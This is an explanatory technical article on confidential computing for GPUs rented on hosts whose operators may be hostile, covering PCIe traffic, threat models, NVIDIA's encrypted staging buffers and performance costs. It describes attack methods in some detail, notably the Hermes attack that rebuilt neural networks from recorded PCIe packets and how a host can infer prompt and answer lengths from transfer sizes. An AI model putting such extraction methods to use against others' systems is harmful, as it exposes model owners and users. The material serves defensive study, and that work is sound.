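# Accelerators on an untrusted host: the threat from an adversary who controls the operating system, hypervisor and PCIe traffic

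## How a host computer drives an accelerator

An accelerator is a processor that takes over heavy calculation from a computer's main processor, the CPU. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs), and much of their work is training and running AI models. The server that holds the accelerator is its host. It runs boot firmware, an operating system and usually a hypervisor, which creates virtual machines (VMs) and assigns memory and devices to them.

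Many companies rent accelerators in someone else's data centre. On an ordinary server, the people who run the machine can read or change the renter's code, model weights, inputs and results. Confidential computing is a group of hardware and software methods that try to prevent this while the host continues to run the machine. It began with CPUs. NVIDIA released the first commercial version for GPUs with its Hopper generation, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of how that system works internally. Looking at how a host and a GPU work together without any protection helps show what such a system has to protect.

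### The link and the addresses

An integrated GPU shares the CPU's memory, while a discrete GPU has its own (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*). Most data-centre GPUs are discrete; NVIDIA's H100, for example, has 80 GB of memory. They usually connect to the CPU over PCIe (Peripheral Component Interconnect Express), though some newer systems use a faster link with shared, coherent memory.

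PCIe carries data in packets, much as a network does. A write takes one packet, with the target address in the header followed by the data. A read takes two packets. The request holds an address and a tag, and the completion returns the data with the same tag. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a format in which a packet holds at most 512 bytes of data, so a large transfer is split into many packets. Either end can send requests, and on an ordinary link the packets are unencrypted.

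The CPU controls a device through memory-mapped input/output (MMIO). Some CPU addresses lead to a device instead of to memory chips, and an ordinary store instruction to one of them becomes a PCIe write. The device's base address registers (BARs) set these addresses. Each BAR opens a window onto the device's control registers or its memory, and engineers also call the window a BAR. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) explains that a device has at most six of these registers and that a 64-bit window uses two. Firmware or the host's operating system fills in these registers when the machine starts and looks for its devices.

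Bulk data moves by direct memory access (DMA), in which the device reads or writes host memory itself, without the CPU copying the data. The device cannot use a program's own addresses, because DMA bypasses the CPU's virtual memory. *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*, by Miller, Henderson and Jelinek, describes how Linux provides an address the device can use. The driver (the software that operates the device) asks the operating system's kernel for a DMA address and passes it to the device. When the device uses that address, a unit called the IOMMU translates it into the buffer's real location. If the IOMMU's tables have no entry for an address, the device cannot reach the memory behind it.

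Because the IOMMU can block a device's memory accesses, the hypervisor can use passthrough, which assigns a physical device to one VM. The VM's own driver then operates the device directly, with little loss of speed. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, DMA is the greatest risk in passthrough, since a device with unrestricted access could overwrite any memory in the machine. The host therefore maps only the assigned VM's memory in the IOMMU's tables. This protects the host and its other customers from the device, but it doesn't protect the VM from the host, which writes the tables.

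A VM adds one more translation on the CPU's side. The VM's operating system keeps page tables that turn a program's address into what it treats as a physical address. The hypervisor keeps a second set, the nested page tables, that turn this into the actual location in memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a malicious hypervisor could use the second set to move pages, map two addresses to the same page, or restore old contents. The GPU also has its own page tables, which brings the number of mappings involved in a single job to five.

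| Starting address | Where it leads | What decides | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program's address inside the VM | The VM's "physical" address | The VM's page tables | The VM's operating system |
| The VM's "physical" address | A place in host memory, or a BAR | Nested page tables | The hypervisor |
| A DMA address sent by the device | A place in host memory | IOMMU tables | The host's operating system or hypervisor |
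| An address inside a BAR | A device register or device memory | The base address registers | Firmware or the host's operating system |
| An address in a GPU command | Device memory, or a DMA address | The GPU's page tables | The GPU driver |

The renter's software writes only the first and the last.

### One request, from prompt to answer

When a user sends a prompt to a chatbot running in an ordinary VM with an NVIDIA GPU passed through to it, much of what happens next takes place in NVIDIA's closed-source driver. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) observed this activity by freezing the driver each time it submitted work and reading the commands it had just written. They used an A40 GPU on a server without a hypervisor. The order of the steps should be the same in a VM with passthrough, though the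 buffers may be in different places.

Before any prompt arrives, the driver maps the GPU's BARs into its own address space, sets up a channel (the queue through which one program submits commands) and builds the GPU's page tables. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) describes a design in which these tables are in device memory and the driver writes them through the BARs. CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for GPU programs, then allocates a buffer in host memory for transfers. The host loads the model's weights and the GPU kernels (compiled programs that run on the GPU, unrelated to the operating system's kernel) from disk into its memory, and DMA copies both into device memory. Both pass through host memory and over the PCIe link in plaintext, and they stay in plaintext in the GPU's memory for as long as the model is loaded.

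The prompt arrives over an encrypted network connection. The chatbot decrypts it and turns it into a list of numbers, called tokens, in the VM's memory. To move the tokens to the GPU, the driver writes commands into a command buffer, which was in host memory on the A40 system. For a 64 MB copy, Yan and colleagues captured fifteen four-byte entries in plaintext, including the source address, destination address and length.

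A prompt is much smaller than that, and for transfers to the GPU below 24 KiB, the driver on their system put the data directly into the command buffer. A thousand tokens at four bytes each take up about 4 KB, so on such a system the prompt would travel inside the command stream. This method reduced start-up time to about 24 nanoseconds, compared with 500 for a transfer by the GPU's dedicated copy engine.

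The driver next adds an eight-byte entry to the channel's queue, with the address and length of the new commands, and moves the pointer that marks the end of the queue. Here the queue is in GPU memory, so the entry crosses PCIe. The driver then rings the doorbell, a register in BAR0 (the GPU's window of control registers), by writing the channel's number to it. This write doesn't go through the operating system, because the driver has the register mapped into its own address space. In a VM, the mapping still goes through the nested page tables, which the hypervisor writes.

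After the doorbell write, the GPU reads the new queue entry from its own memory and fetches the commands from host memory by DMA. The IOMMU's tables determine which physical memory the GPU reads in that fetch. A front-end unit sends copy commands to a copy engine and compute commands to the compute engines. The command that starts a GPU kernel contains the code's address, its entry point, the number of threads and the parameters. Anyone who can alter that command can choose what the GPU runs and on which data.

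The GPU now computes, holding the weights, prompt and intermediate values in plaintext in its own memory. One answer takes many kernel launches, and how much of this activity crosses the link depends on the software version. Yan and colleagues launched a prepared chain of 2,000 kernels with two versions of CUDA. Version 11.8 issued 45,476 bytes of commands and rang the doorbell repeatedly, while version 13.0 issued 2,216 bytes and rang it once.

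Finally, a copy engine writes the output into a host buffer by DMA. The last command in the batch makes the GPU write a preset number to a preset address. The engines work through their commands in order, so once that number appears, all the earlier commands have finished. The chatbot waits for the number, reads the result in plaintext, encrypts it for the network and sends it.

AMD's GPUs work in much the same way. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* page describes a circular queue with a read pointer and a write pointer, and a doorbell that is part of one of the device's BARs. A write to the doorbell wakes firmware on the GPU, which then processes the queue. The points of exposure therefore come more from the general design than from one manufacturer's product.

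### Where a confidential VM's protection stops

A confidential VM is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the hypervisor. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and Arm's is CCA. In AMD's design, an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts everything the VM stores in its private memory, using a key that the hypervisor never holds. When the VM pauses and the hypervisor takes over, the processor also encrypts the VM's registers. Further checks detect when the hypervisor swaps or remaps the VM's pages. None of these designs guarantees availability, because the host still controls processor time, memory and power, and can stop the VM at any time.

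This protection ends at the processor package. Asad and colleagues place the cores, the caches, the memory controller and a small security processor inside it. The memory chips, the memory bus and every device on PCIe are outside. An ordinary device is therefore not allowed to read a confidential VM's private memory, and it couldn't decrypt that memory anyway, because the key stays in the processor.

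This is tolerable for disks and network cards. The VM encrypts its data in software and leaves the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is shared memory that the hypervisor can read and the device can reach by DMA. A disk can store ciphertext and a network card can deliver it, but a GPU has to compute on the plaintext unless the work uses cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data. Wang and Oswald credit hardware protection with better performance and easier deployment than those methods. For work on the scale of a large model, the GPU must therefore hold plaintext, so the protected area has to be extended to include the GPU.

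That takes two tools. The first is authenticated encryption, which hides a message and makes changes to it detectable. The sender encrypts the data under a shared key and computes a short tag from the result. The receiver checks the tag before using the data, and an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for altered data. An old message with its old tag would still pass, so both ends also keep a counter that they include in the calculation and advance with each message. A replayed message then fails the check because the receiver's counter has changed. Gu and colleagues found this scheme in NVIDIA's copy engines, where every channel has separate counters for traffic to and from the GPU.

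The second tool, attestation, guards against giving the encryption key to an impostor, which would make encryption nearly useless. The device or VM produces a signed report with measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of its firmware or starting software. The signing key traces back to a secret that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. A verifier checks the signature, compares the measurements with a list of approved values, and only then sends keys or data. An H100's report contains 64 measurement records. Asad and colleagues note that attestation shows which code started but does not detect flaws in approved code.

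Even with both tools in place, the job still crosses ground that the host controls. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, count as attack surface every interface between the VM's kernel and the untrusted host that the hardware does not cover. Applied to an accelerator, and with the hardware itself added, the places where data or control leaves protection are these:

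- Host memory shared for transfers, through which weights, code, inputs and results pass on their way to the device and back.
- The PCIe link, where someone with access to the hardware can record packets or change them.
- Command buffers, queue entries, pointers, doorbell writes and completion signals, which direct the GPU's work and also reveal when it happens.
- The BARs. On a GPU outside confidential mode, an administrator of the host can use them to read and change control registers and device memory.
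- The nested page tables, the IOMMU's tables and the placement of the BARs, which together decide where an access really ends up.
- The device's PCI configuration space and the interrupts that the host delivers to the VM.
- The choice of device. The host decides which accelerator the VM receives and may have changed its firmware beforehand.
- The VM's firmware, bootloader, kernel and start-up options, all of which the host loads and none of which the renter can rely on before attestation.
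- The host's memory chips, which hold the confidential VM's encrypted pages outside the processor package.

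## What the adversary controls and what it cannot do

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do, and which parts of a system the defender has to trust. For a rented accelerator, the attacker is anyone who runs the host or has broken into it, whether the company that owns the data centre, one of its technicians, or an intruder with administrator rights. Gu and colleagues list this attacker's powers in detail, starting from the assumptions behind Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs and adding the powers that come with a GPU.

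### The adversary's powers

On the CPU's side of the machine, the adversary controls:

- the boot firmware, which runs before any operating system and decides what loads next;
- system management mode, a processor mode in which firmware runs with more privilege than the operating system and out of its sight;
- the host's operating system and hypervisor;
- the other peripherals in the machine, many of which can use DMA;
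- host memory, although a confidential VM's private pages are there only in encrypted form.

With a GPU in the machine, the adversary can also:

- record and change the traffic between the CPU and the GPU;
- change the GPU's settings, with tools on the host or through the baseboard management controller;
- flash the GPU's start-up firmware (its VBIOS) or update its other firmware;
- detach and reattach the GPU, move it from one confidential VM to another, or pull the card out of its slot.

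The management controller is a small second computer on the motherboard, with its own memory and network interface, that operators use to manage servers remotely. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), it gives a technician the equivalent of a local screen and keyboard, control of the power, and access to each GPU's firmware updates and performance counters. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs block every such path to the renter's data and expose only anonymous information about the card's health. They also disable JTAG, a port engineers use to debug chips.

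The adversary can flash firmware, but these GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, which is presumably why NVIDIA lists software rollback as a separate threat.

A hostile tenant can also attack the host. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary GPU code to gain full control of a host with its IOMMU switched on.

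### What the model leaves out

Every version of the threat model excludes denial of service, because the host can always stop a job. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a software-only method for checking what a GPU runs, excludes it for that reason. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that a hypervisor that stops a job still cannot read the encryption keys, which disappear when the VM closes or the GPU resets.

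The other standard exclusion is opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. The H100 and similar GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Volos and colleagues argued in 2018 that the silicon connections inside such a package are extremely hard to reach. Ordinary CPU memory, by contrast, is connected by copper tracks on a circuit board, where an attacker can easily read or change the signals. Gu and colleagues add that probing a modern multi-layer package has a high chance of destroying the chip.

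This exclusion lets the GPU keep plaintext in its memory and work at full speed. CPUs have traditionally protected memory by storing an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication tag for every 64 bytes of data, according to *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 designs for protected accelerators. Designers who trust the package don't need this scheme, which would use up 16 GB on an 80 GB GPU, even before adding the tree of hashes that protects the counters.

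The argument applies only to memory inside the package, though. Many cheaper GPUs use GDDR memory, which sits in separate chips on the board. Wang and colleagues think an attacker could probe those chips unless the accelerator encrypts the data in them.

Side channels get less consistent treatment. They leak information through timing, power use or memory access patterns, without giving the attacker a direct view of the data. Volos and colleagues exclude them but call them a serious concern. NVIDIA addresses part of the problem by disabling the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, since an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

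Tampering during manufacture is mostly outside the model as well. Volos and colleagues exclude a malicious layer of silicon inserted between the GPU and its memory during assembly. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, excludes attacks at the chip factory in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023), but includes "gross" changes such as an added debugging port.

### Three versions compared

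Graviton, SAGE and NVIDIA's confidential mode all assume a hostile operating system and hypervisor. Graviton and SAGE rely on Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM. Researchers call both enclaves and confidential VMs trusted execution environments (TEEs).

| | Graviton (2018) | SAGE (2022) | NVIDIA's confidential mode (2026 analysis) |
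|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted software on the CPU | An SGX enclave with the application and GPU runtime | An SGX enclave with the verifier, plus the GPU runtime and driver outside it | The whole confidential VM |
| GPU driver | Untrusted | Trusted, but outside the enclave | Trusted, inside the confidential VM |
| PCIe traffic | The adversary can read or alter it | The adversary can read it and inject packets | The adversary can read or alter it |
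| Host memory | The adversary can tap the memory bus | The adversary can tap the memory bus | The adversary can access it |
| GPU firmware | Trusted | Not discussed separately | The adversary can flash it, but the GPU checks signatures |
| Main exclusions | Side channels, denial of service, attacks inside the packages | Attacks on the GPU chip or on SGX, denial of service | Denial of service, opening the package |

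Graviton and NVIDIA differ most in how they treat the driver. Graviton lets the adversary control the driver and makes the GPU check its requests. NVIDIA puts the driver inside the confidential VM, out of the host's reach. This makes the trusted computing base (all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold) much larger, because it now includes the VM's entire operating system. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

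SAGE's threat model is the hardest to defend. It gives the adversary complete control of the operating system, yet its trusted computing base includes a driver that runs under that operating system, outside the enclave. Ivanov and colleagues assume that this driver behaves correctly, and suggest that an open-source driver could later be moved into SGX.

Researchers haven't settled whether the driver should run inside a TEE on the CPU. Wang and colleagues count 23 designs that put the accelerator's whole software stack in one, 19 that protect the renter's workload there but not the driver, and 9 that use no CPU TEE. A driver can allocate memory and submit work without reading the data, so it can run outside the TEE if the data stays encrypted and something else checks the driver's work.

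### Three strengths of adversary

Sorting adversaries by what they can reach is more useful than sorting them by whether they have "physical access", because that term could mean anything from plugging in a card to scraping open a chip.

An adversary who attacks only through software needs administrator rights and can work from another country. A design can stop this attacker by isolating memory and device registers, without encrypting the PCIe link. HIX, a 2019 design that changes the processor and its PCIe connection, provides this level of protection, but Gu and colleagues note that it doesn't protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Wang and colleagues list four designs that leave traffic on the link in plaintext, including HIX, Cronus and XpuTEE.

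The next adversary adds a tap on PCIe. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe bus analysers, common industry tools that sit between the host and a card and quietly record everything that crosses the connector. Gu and colleagues note that researchers have reconstructed deep-learning models by snooping on unencrypted memory and PCIe buses. Graviton, SAGE and NVIDIA's confidential mode all assume a tap and encrypt sensitive data before it crosses the link. Newer schemes from Intel, AMD and Arm (TDX Connect, SEV-TIO and RME-DA) also assume a tap, and encrypt the PCIe packets themselves.

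The strongest of the three can also reach the memory modules. The threat models of Graviton, SAGE and NVIDIA's confidential mode all give the adversary this access, but these designs leave the protection of host memory to the CPU. Graviton (Volos and colleagues) relied on an SGX encryption engine that guaranteed both integrity and freshness, meaning that the processor would detect altered data and old copies substituted for the latest one. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel and AMD leave memory integrity out of their threat models for confidential VMs. The processor still checks which VM owns each page, which constrains the hypervisor, but an attacker at the memory slot can bypass that check. A system from 2026 can therefore have a weaker defence than one from 2018, even if their threat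 models describe the same attacker.

The Intel, AMD and Arm schemes secure the link to the accelerator but leave protection of the memory on its board to the device maker, so Wang and colleagues list all three as lacking encryption for that memory. Of the 51 designs they survey, they find 30 open to some physical attack because a memory or link is unencrypted.

### The attack surface in sixteen classes

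Wang and colleagues classify attacks by target and by time. Attacks on the task target its code, data, page tables or buffer pointers. Attacks on the environment target the accelerator's software, registers or hardware. Attacks on authenticity replace the real task or device with a false one. Each kind can happen while the task is in host memory, before or after the computation, or while it is on the accelerator. The survey further divides these attacks by the attacker's position, which gives sixteen classes.

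| Target | In host memory, before or after computing | On the accelerator, during computing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The operating system, the hypervisor or a physical attacker reads, alters or replays it (3 classes) | The operating system or hypervisor reaches into accelerator memory; another job on the accelerator spies on it; a physical attacker taps PCIe or accelerator memory (5) |
| Environment | The host corrupts scheduling or memory management, or feeds false values to protected software (2) | The operating system or hypervisor rewrites registers through MMIO; a physical attacker alters MMIO traffic or the device (4) |
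| Authenticity | The host supplies the wrong data or model (1) | The host supplies the wrong device or an emulated one (1) |

Many of these attacks do not access the secret data. If the host changes a buffer pointer, the accelerator will compute on the wrong input. If the host drops a command or runs one twice, the answer can be wrong even though every command is genuine. Feeding false values to protected software is known as an Iago attack. For example, the host might give the wrong address for a page table, so that the software protects a region that holds nothing important.

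In the chatbot request from the previous section, attacks on the task target the weights and the prompt. Attacks on the environment target the command queue, the doorbell and the other device registers, and attacks on authenticity exploit the host's ability to choose the GPU.

Wang and colleagues consider a discrete GPU harder to attack directly from the CPU than an integrated one, but this is true only if something protects the BARs.

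None of the scheme's sixteen classes covers a host that alters nothing and only watches when commands arrive and how much data moves. Such a host can learn something about the workload even if every byte is encrypted.

### Where the designs put the controls

The same survey classifies the designs by where the controlling component sits. Host-type designs put it on the CPU, in firmware or in a small piece of privileged software that decides who may access the accelerator. They mostly reuse the CPU's existing protections, so designers can often add them through a software update without changing the accelerator.

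Accelerator-type designs, such as Graviton and the H100, put the controller in the device, on its board, or in separate hardware on the PCIe link. They usually need new hardware but can work with several makes of CPU.

Three of the four mixed designs in the survey are the Intel, AMD and Arm schemes. These use TDISP, a standard for locking a device's configuration and admitting the device to a confidential VM.

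| Setting | Host-type | Accelerator-type | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete accelerator, as in most data centres | 5 | 26 | 3 | 34 |
| Accelerator integrated with the CPU, as in phones and edge devices | 11 | 5 | 1 | 17 |

Researchers build the protection into the device on Intel and AMD servers because they can't change the firmware there. On small Arm and RISC-V systems they can change it, and the accelerator shares the CPU's memory anyway.

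The type of design also affects which adversary it can stop. Privileged software on the CPU can block a hypervisor but can't detect a tap on the link. HIX, Cronus and XpuTEE, which leave the link in plaintext, are all host-type. But a host-type design can encrypt its PCIe traffic, as ACAI does on Arm.

Wang and colleagues recommend host-type designs to cloud providers that use commercial accelerators, because providers can modify the trusted software themselves. This is awkward for a renter who distrusts the provider, because the provider would be writing the component that is supposed to keep the provider out. The renter would need attestation, and preferably the source code, to check that component.

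### Does physical access belong in the model?

The industry has no single definition of what the adversary can do. The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model includes what it calls basic physical attacks, such as monitoring a bus, extracting data from chilled memory chips and plugging a hostile device into a PCIe port. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope. The consortium also acknowledges "grey areas" where vendors differ, particularly over integrity, rollback and replay.

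NVIDIA follows this division. Nertney and Mandakolathur state the goal that interposers on PCIe and the host's DDR memory must not leak data or code. A memory interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and reads or alters the traffic. But NVIDIA relies on the CPU makers to protect the host's memory, and those makers don't accept the same goal.

The disagreement became public in October 2025 with TEE.fail, an attack that uses an interposer to read encrypted memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD had no plans for a fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), left the company's exclusion of physical attacks unchanged. NVIDIA's GPUs are affected too, because their confidential mode depends on a confidential VM. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the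 attack also breaks GPU attestation.

This attack appears to be in scope under the Consortium's definition. It monitors a bus, and the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a report that it takes three minutes. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), he calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The question matters to many customers because, as Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, these products are used in blockchains, virtually every cloud service, AI, finance and defence contracting.

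The vendors have a case, because an attacker with an interposer has to visit the machine, whereas a software flaw can expose thousands of machines at once. Stronger memory protection also adds overhead, which grows when the accelerator's memory needs it too. Wang and colleagues simulated language models of 1.1 to 9 billion parameters on an accelerator whose memory encryption used different block sizes from the CPU's. Keeping the two consistent added 40 to 45% to the computing time while the models generated text.

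The exclusion matters little to a renter who distrusts only other customers or remote intruders, but it matters more to one who distrusts the data centre's operator, because the operator has the easiest access to the memory slots.

Renters can't easily tell which situation they are in, because attestation identifies the processor and the software but not the company housing the machine. Rezabek and colleagues propose that cloud providers publish the hardware identifiers of their CPUs, so that a renter can match an attestation report to a known provider. They also suggest having an outside party certify the site. Both measures would help a renter who trusts one provider and wants to be sure of getting it. A renter who trusts no provider needs a threat model that includes physical attacks. Rezabek and colleagues also want this but consider it less likely, because it would require new processor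 designs.

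## Data crossing PCIe through staging buffers

A recording of unencrypted PCIe traffic can be enough to rebuild a whole AI model. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with the Hermes attack, released in 2020 and presented at USENIX Security in 2021. Encryption between the confidential VM and the GPU now stops that attack on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Depending on the workload, this encryption can reduce the GPU's speed by almost nothing or by more than half.

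### The Hermes attack

Zhu and colleagues considered a company that sells its neural network inside a device. The customer keeps the device on its premises and might prefer to copy the network rather than pay for a licence every year. Their attack targets only the link between the host and the GPU, which they assume are each well protected.

The researchers recorded the traffic with a commercial bus analyser. They tested the attack on three consumer GPUs, from the GT 730 to the RTX 2080 Ti, and on three image classifiers with between 274,442 and 15 million parameters. The packets were harder to interpret than to capture because NVIDIA hadn't documented its command formats, packets arrived out of order, and only 1 to 2% of them were useful. Classifying a single handwritten digit on the GT 730 produced more than a million packets, of which about 20,000 were relevant.

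The team first ran networks they already knew on the same GPUs to learn the format of each command and which compiled GPU kernel belongs to which type of layer. They then recorded the victim network while it classified one image, sorted the packets, and picked out the commands that launch kernels. The code address in each command identifies the layer, and the input and output addresses show how the layers connect. To find a layer's weights, they traced its input address back to the command that had first carried the data to the GPU.

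Rebuilding a network took between 5 and 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies had the same accuracy as the originals, which was 98.25% for the digit classifier and 93.59% and 91.45% for the other two. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which do nothing outside training.

These networks were tiny by today's standards. The analyser had 8 GB of memory, half for each direction, and a 500 MB network would have slightly overflowed it because of the other traffic. Zhu and colleagues point to an analyser with 64 GB, and suggest recording a large model in parts over several runs. The attacker must also be recording when the weights cross the link, because they stay in the GPU's memory afterwards. An operator who controls the host can make them cross again by restarting the VM. Prompts and answers, however, cross the link with every request.

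The paper considers several defences. Disguising the commands would slow but not stop an attacker, who could also filter out decoy traffic by its channel. Encryption would work, but the GPUs of the time had no circuits for it.

### The encrypted path on an H100

An H100 in confidential mode exchanges data with the VM through a staging buffer, as disks and network cards do. It keeps the plaintext in its compute protected region, a part of its memory that the host can't read. A transfer to the GPU has five steps:

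1. The program calls CUDA's usual copy function. The data is in plaintext in the VM's private memory.
2. The CUDA library encrypts the data on the CPU and computes an authentication tag.
3. The library puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer.
4. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext by DMA over PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the data and writes the plaintext into the compute protected region.

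To return a result, the copy engine encrypts it under a different key and writes it to the staging buffer. The CUDA library checks the tag and decrypts the result into private memory. The program needs no changes.

*PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that CUDA combines steps 2 and 3: it reads plaintext from private memory and writes the ciphertext straight into the staging buffer. Large transfers go through the buffer in pieces. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) counted 17,505 decryption calls during a transfer of 8.25 GiB out of a B200, a GPU from the generation after Hopper. Each call handled about 517 KB, the size of the staging buffer.

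A hypervisor that reads the staging buffer and a technician who taps the PCIe link both get the same ciphertext, so one layer of encryption protects the data in both places.

The GPU also limits where plaintext can go. Gu and colleagues describe how a compute engine working in the protected region faults if it tries to access memory outside it. The copy engines can write outside the region, but they encrypt any data they copy from it. A faulty GPU kernel therefore can't write the weights to host memory in plaintext.

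### Three kinds of engine and 44 keys

Three kinds of engine inside the GPU handle protected traffic. The copy engines move bulk data such as weights, prompts and results, and have circuits for both encryption and decryption. An H100 exposes eight of them to software.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) is a small processor that starts the GPU and manages its resources. It communicates only with the kernel-mode driver, the part of NVIDIA's driver that runs in the VM's operating system kernel.

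SEC2, a security processor, checks signed commands, sets up the secure channels that later carry work, and erases memory that a program has freed. It can decrypt but not encrypt, so its completion signals to the driver travel unprotected.

Gu and colleagues list the session keys, the temporary keys that the VM and these engines share:

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | The driver's commands and the GSP's replies, with a key for each direction | 2 |
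| GSP | Memory transfers to and from the GSP, with a key for each direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, with a key for each of two types | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from user programs, with one key for encryption and one for signatures | 2 |
| SEC2 | Work from the kernel's drivers, with one key for encryption and one for signatures | 2 |
| SEC2 | Commands to erase memory, with one key for encryption and one for signatures | 2 |
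| Copy engines | Bulk data: 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 (user programs and kernel drivers) | 32 |
| **Total** | | **44** |

The driver and the GPU derive all 44 keys from one secret, which they agree on when the driver starts. But a key can exist without being used. Gu and colleagues found that the driver signed its commands to erase memory but never used the key for encrypting them.

The keys last only as long as the driver is loaded. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) explains that unloading the driver destroys the shared secret, and the GPU then accepts no new session until a reset has wiped the GPU. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded between jobs.

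### How the message counter works

The copy engines use AES-GCM, a standard method of authenticated encryption. AES takes a key *K* and turns any 16-byte block into another that looks random to anyone without the key. GCM uses those random-looking blocks to mask the message. It also needs an initialisation vector (IV), a number that must be different for every message under the same key. For the usual 12-byte IV, each plaintext block P becomes a ciphertext block C, and the whole message gets one tag T:

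Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, IV ∥ i+1)

T = GHASH(H, C) ⊕ AES(K, IV ∥ 1)

Here ⊕ is a bit-by-bit exclusive-or, ∥ joins two values, and H is a secret value computed from the key. GHASH condenses all the ciphertext blocks, along with any unencrypted header, into 16 bytes. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and IV. If the two tags match, the receiver removes the mask by applying it again.

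Reusing an IV would apply the same mask to two messages. An attacker could then learn the exclusive-or of their plaintexts and would find it easier to forge tags.

In NVIDIA's design, the CPU and GPU each keep a message counter and use it as the IV. Tan and colleagues explain that the two agree on a starting value and each add one after every transfer, so they never need to send the IV.

Suppose both counters for traffic to the GPU are at 41. The VM encrypts one user's prompt as message 41 and another user's as message 42. The host controls the staging buffer and can put whatever it likes there:

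| What the host does | What the receiver checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers both messages intact | 41 with IV 41, then 42 with IV 42 | Both tags match, and the counter moves to 43 |
| Flips one bit of message 41 | The altered ciphertext with IV 41 | Mismatch |
| Delivers 41 again in place of 42 | Message 41 with IV 42 | Mismatch |
| Swaps the two messages | Message 42 with IV 41 | Mismatch |
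| Drops 41 and delivers 42 | Message 42 with IV 41 | Mismatch |
| Returns 41 to the VM as if it were the GPU's answer | Message 41 with the key for the opposite direction | Mismatch |

The host could also withhold message 42 and everything after it. No check would fail, because no message would arrive to be checked. The only evidence in the VM would be the missing signal that confirms the copy, which the host can't fake because the copy engine encrypts it too. This is denial of service, which the threat model excludes.

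AES-GCM doesn't hide a message's length, because the ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. The host also sees when each transfer happens and in which direction. Tan and colleagues found that when language-model software moves parts of a model or its working data in and out of the GPU, the transfers are usually larger than 128 KB, while its other transfers are usually smaller than 8 KB. A host could therefore tell the two kinds apart by size. If each token takes four bytes, the host can also estimate the prompt's length from the size of the incoming transfer. Serving software typically copies new tokens back to the CPU after every step, so the host can estimate the answer's length by counting those copies. Serving many users in one batch makes both estimates less accurate.

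### What the encryption costs

Published measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode range from less than 1% to training steps that take 41.6 times as long. Most of the difference comes from how many bytes a job sends over an encrypted path per calculation.

Calculations barely slow down, because the GPU works on plaintext in its own memory. *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), by Phala, a confidential AI company, reports that matrix multiplication on a B300 runs at 0.998 times normal speed.

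Encryption makes copying much slower. Tan and colleagues measured 55 GB/s for large copies to an H100 without encryption and 5.8 GB/s with it. Asad and Grunseid reached about 10 GB/s on a B200. The CPU is the bottleneck because only about one core at a time encrypts for each GPU. Using more threads slowed copies to the GPU further, to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. NVIDIA recommends version 3.5 or later of OpenSSL, the encryption library, because these versions use the CPU's wider instructions.

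*GPU Confidential Computing*, a blog post about these discrepancies, calculates how many operations a job must perform per byte transferred to keep the GPU busy. For an H100 that performs 990 trillion operations a second and an encrypted path of 4 GB/s, an early NVIDIA figure, the result is 990 trillion ÷ 4 billion = 247,500 operations per byte.

Answering a prompt easily exceeds this threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 16 trillion operations. The prompt occupies about 4 KB, which gives 4 billion operations per byte. It crosses PCIe in one microsecond, and the GPU then computes for at least 16 milliseconds.

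Training on several GPUs can fall far below the threshold. In data-parallel training, each GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. In each step, the GPUs average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust the weights. If N GPUs each hold S bytes of gradients, the usual method moves 2(N−1)/N × S bytes per GPU. For a model with a billion parameters, two bytes per gradient and four GPUs, that is 3 GB, which takes 0.75 seconds at 4 GB/s. The post assumes the step would otherwise take about 0.1 seconds.

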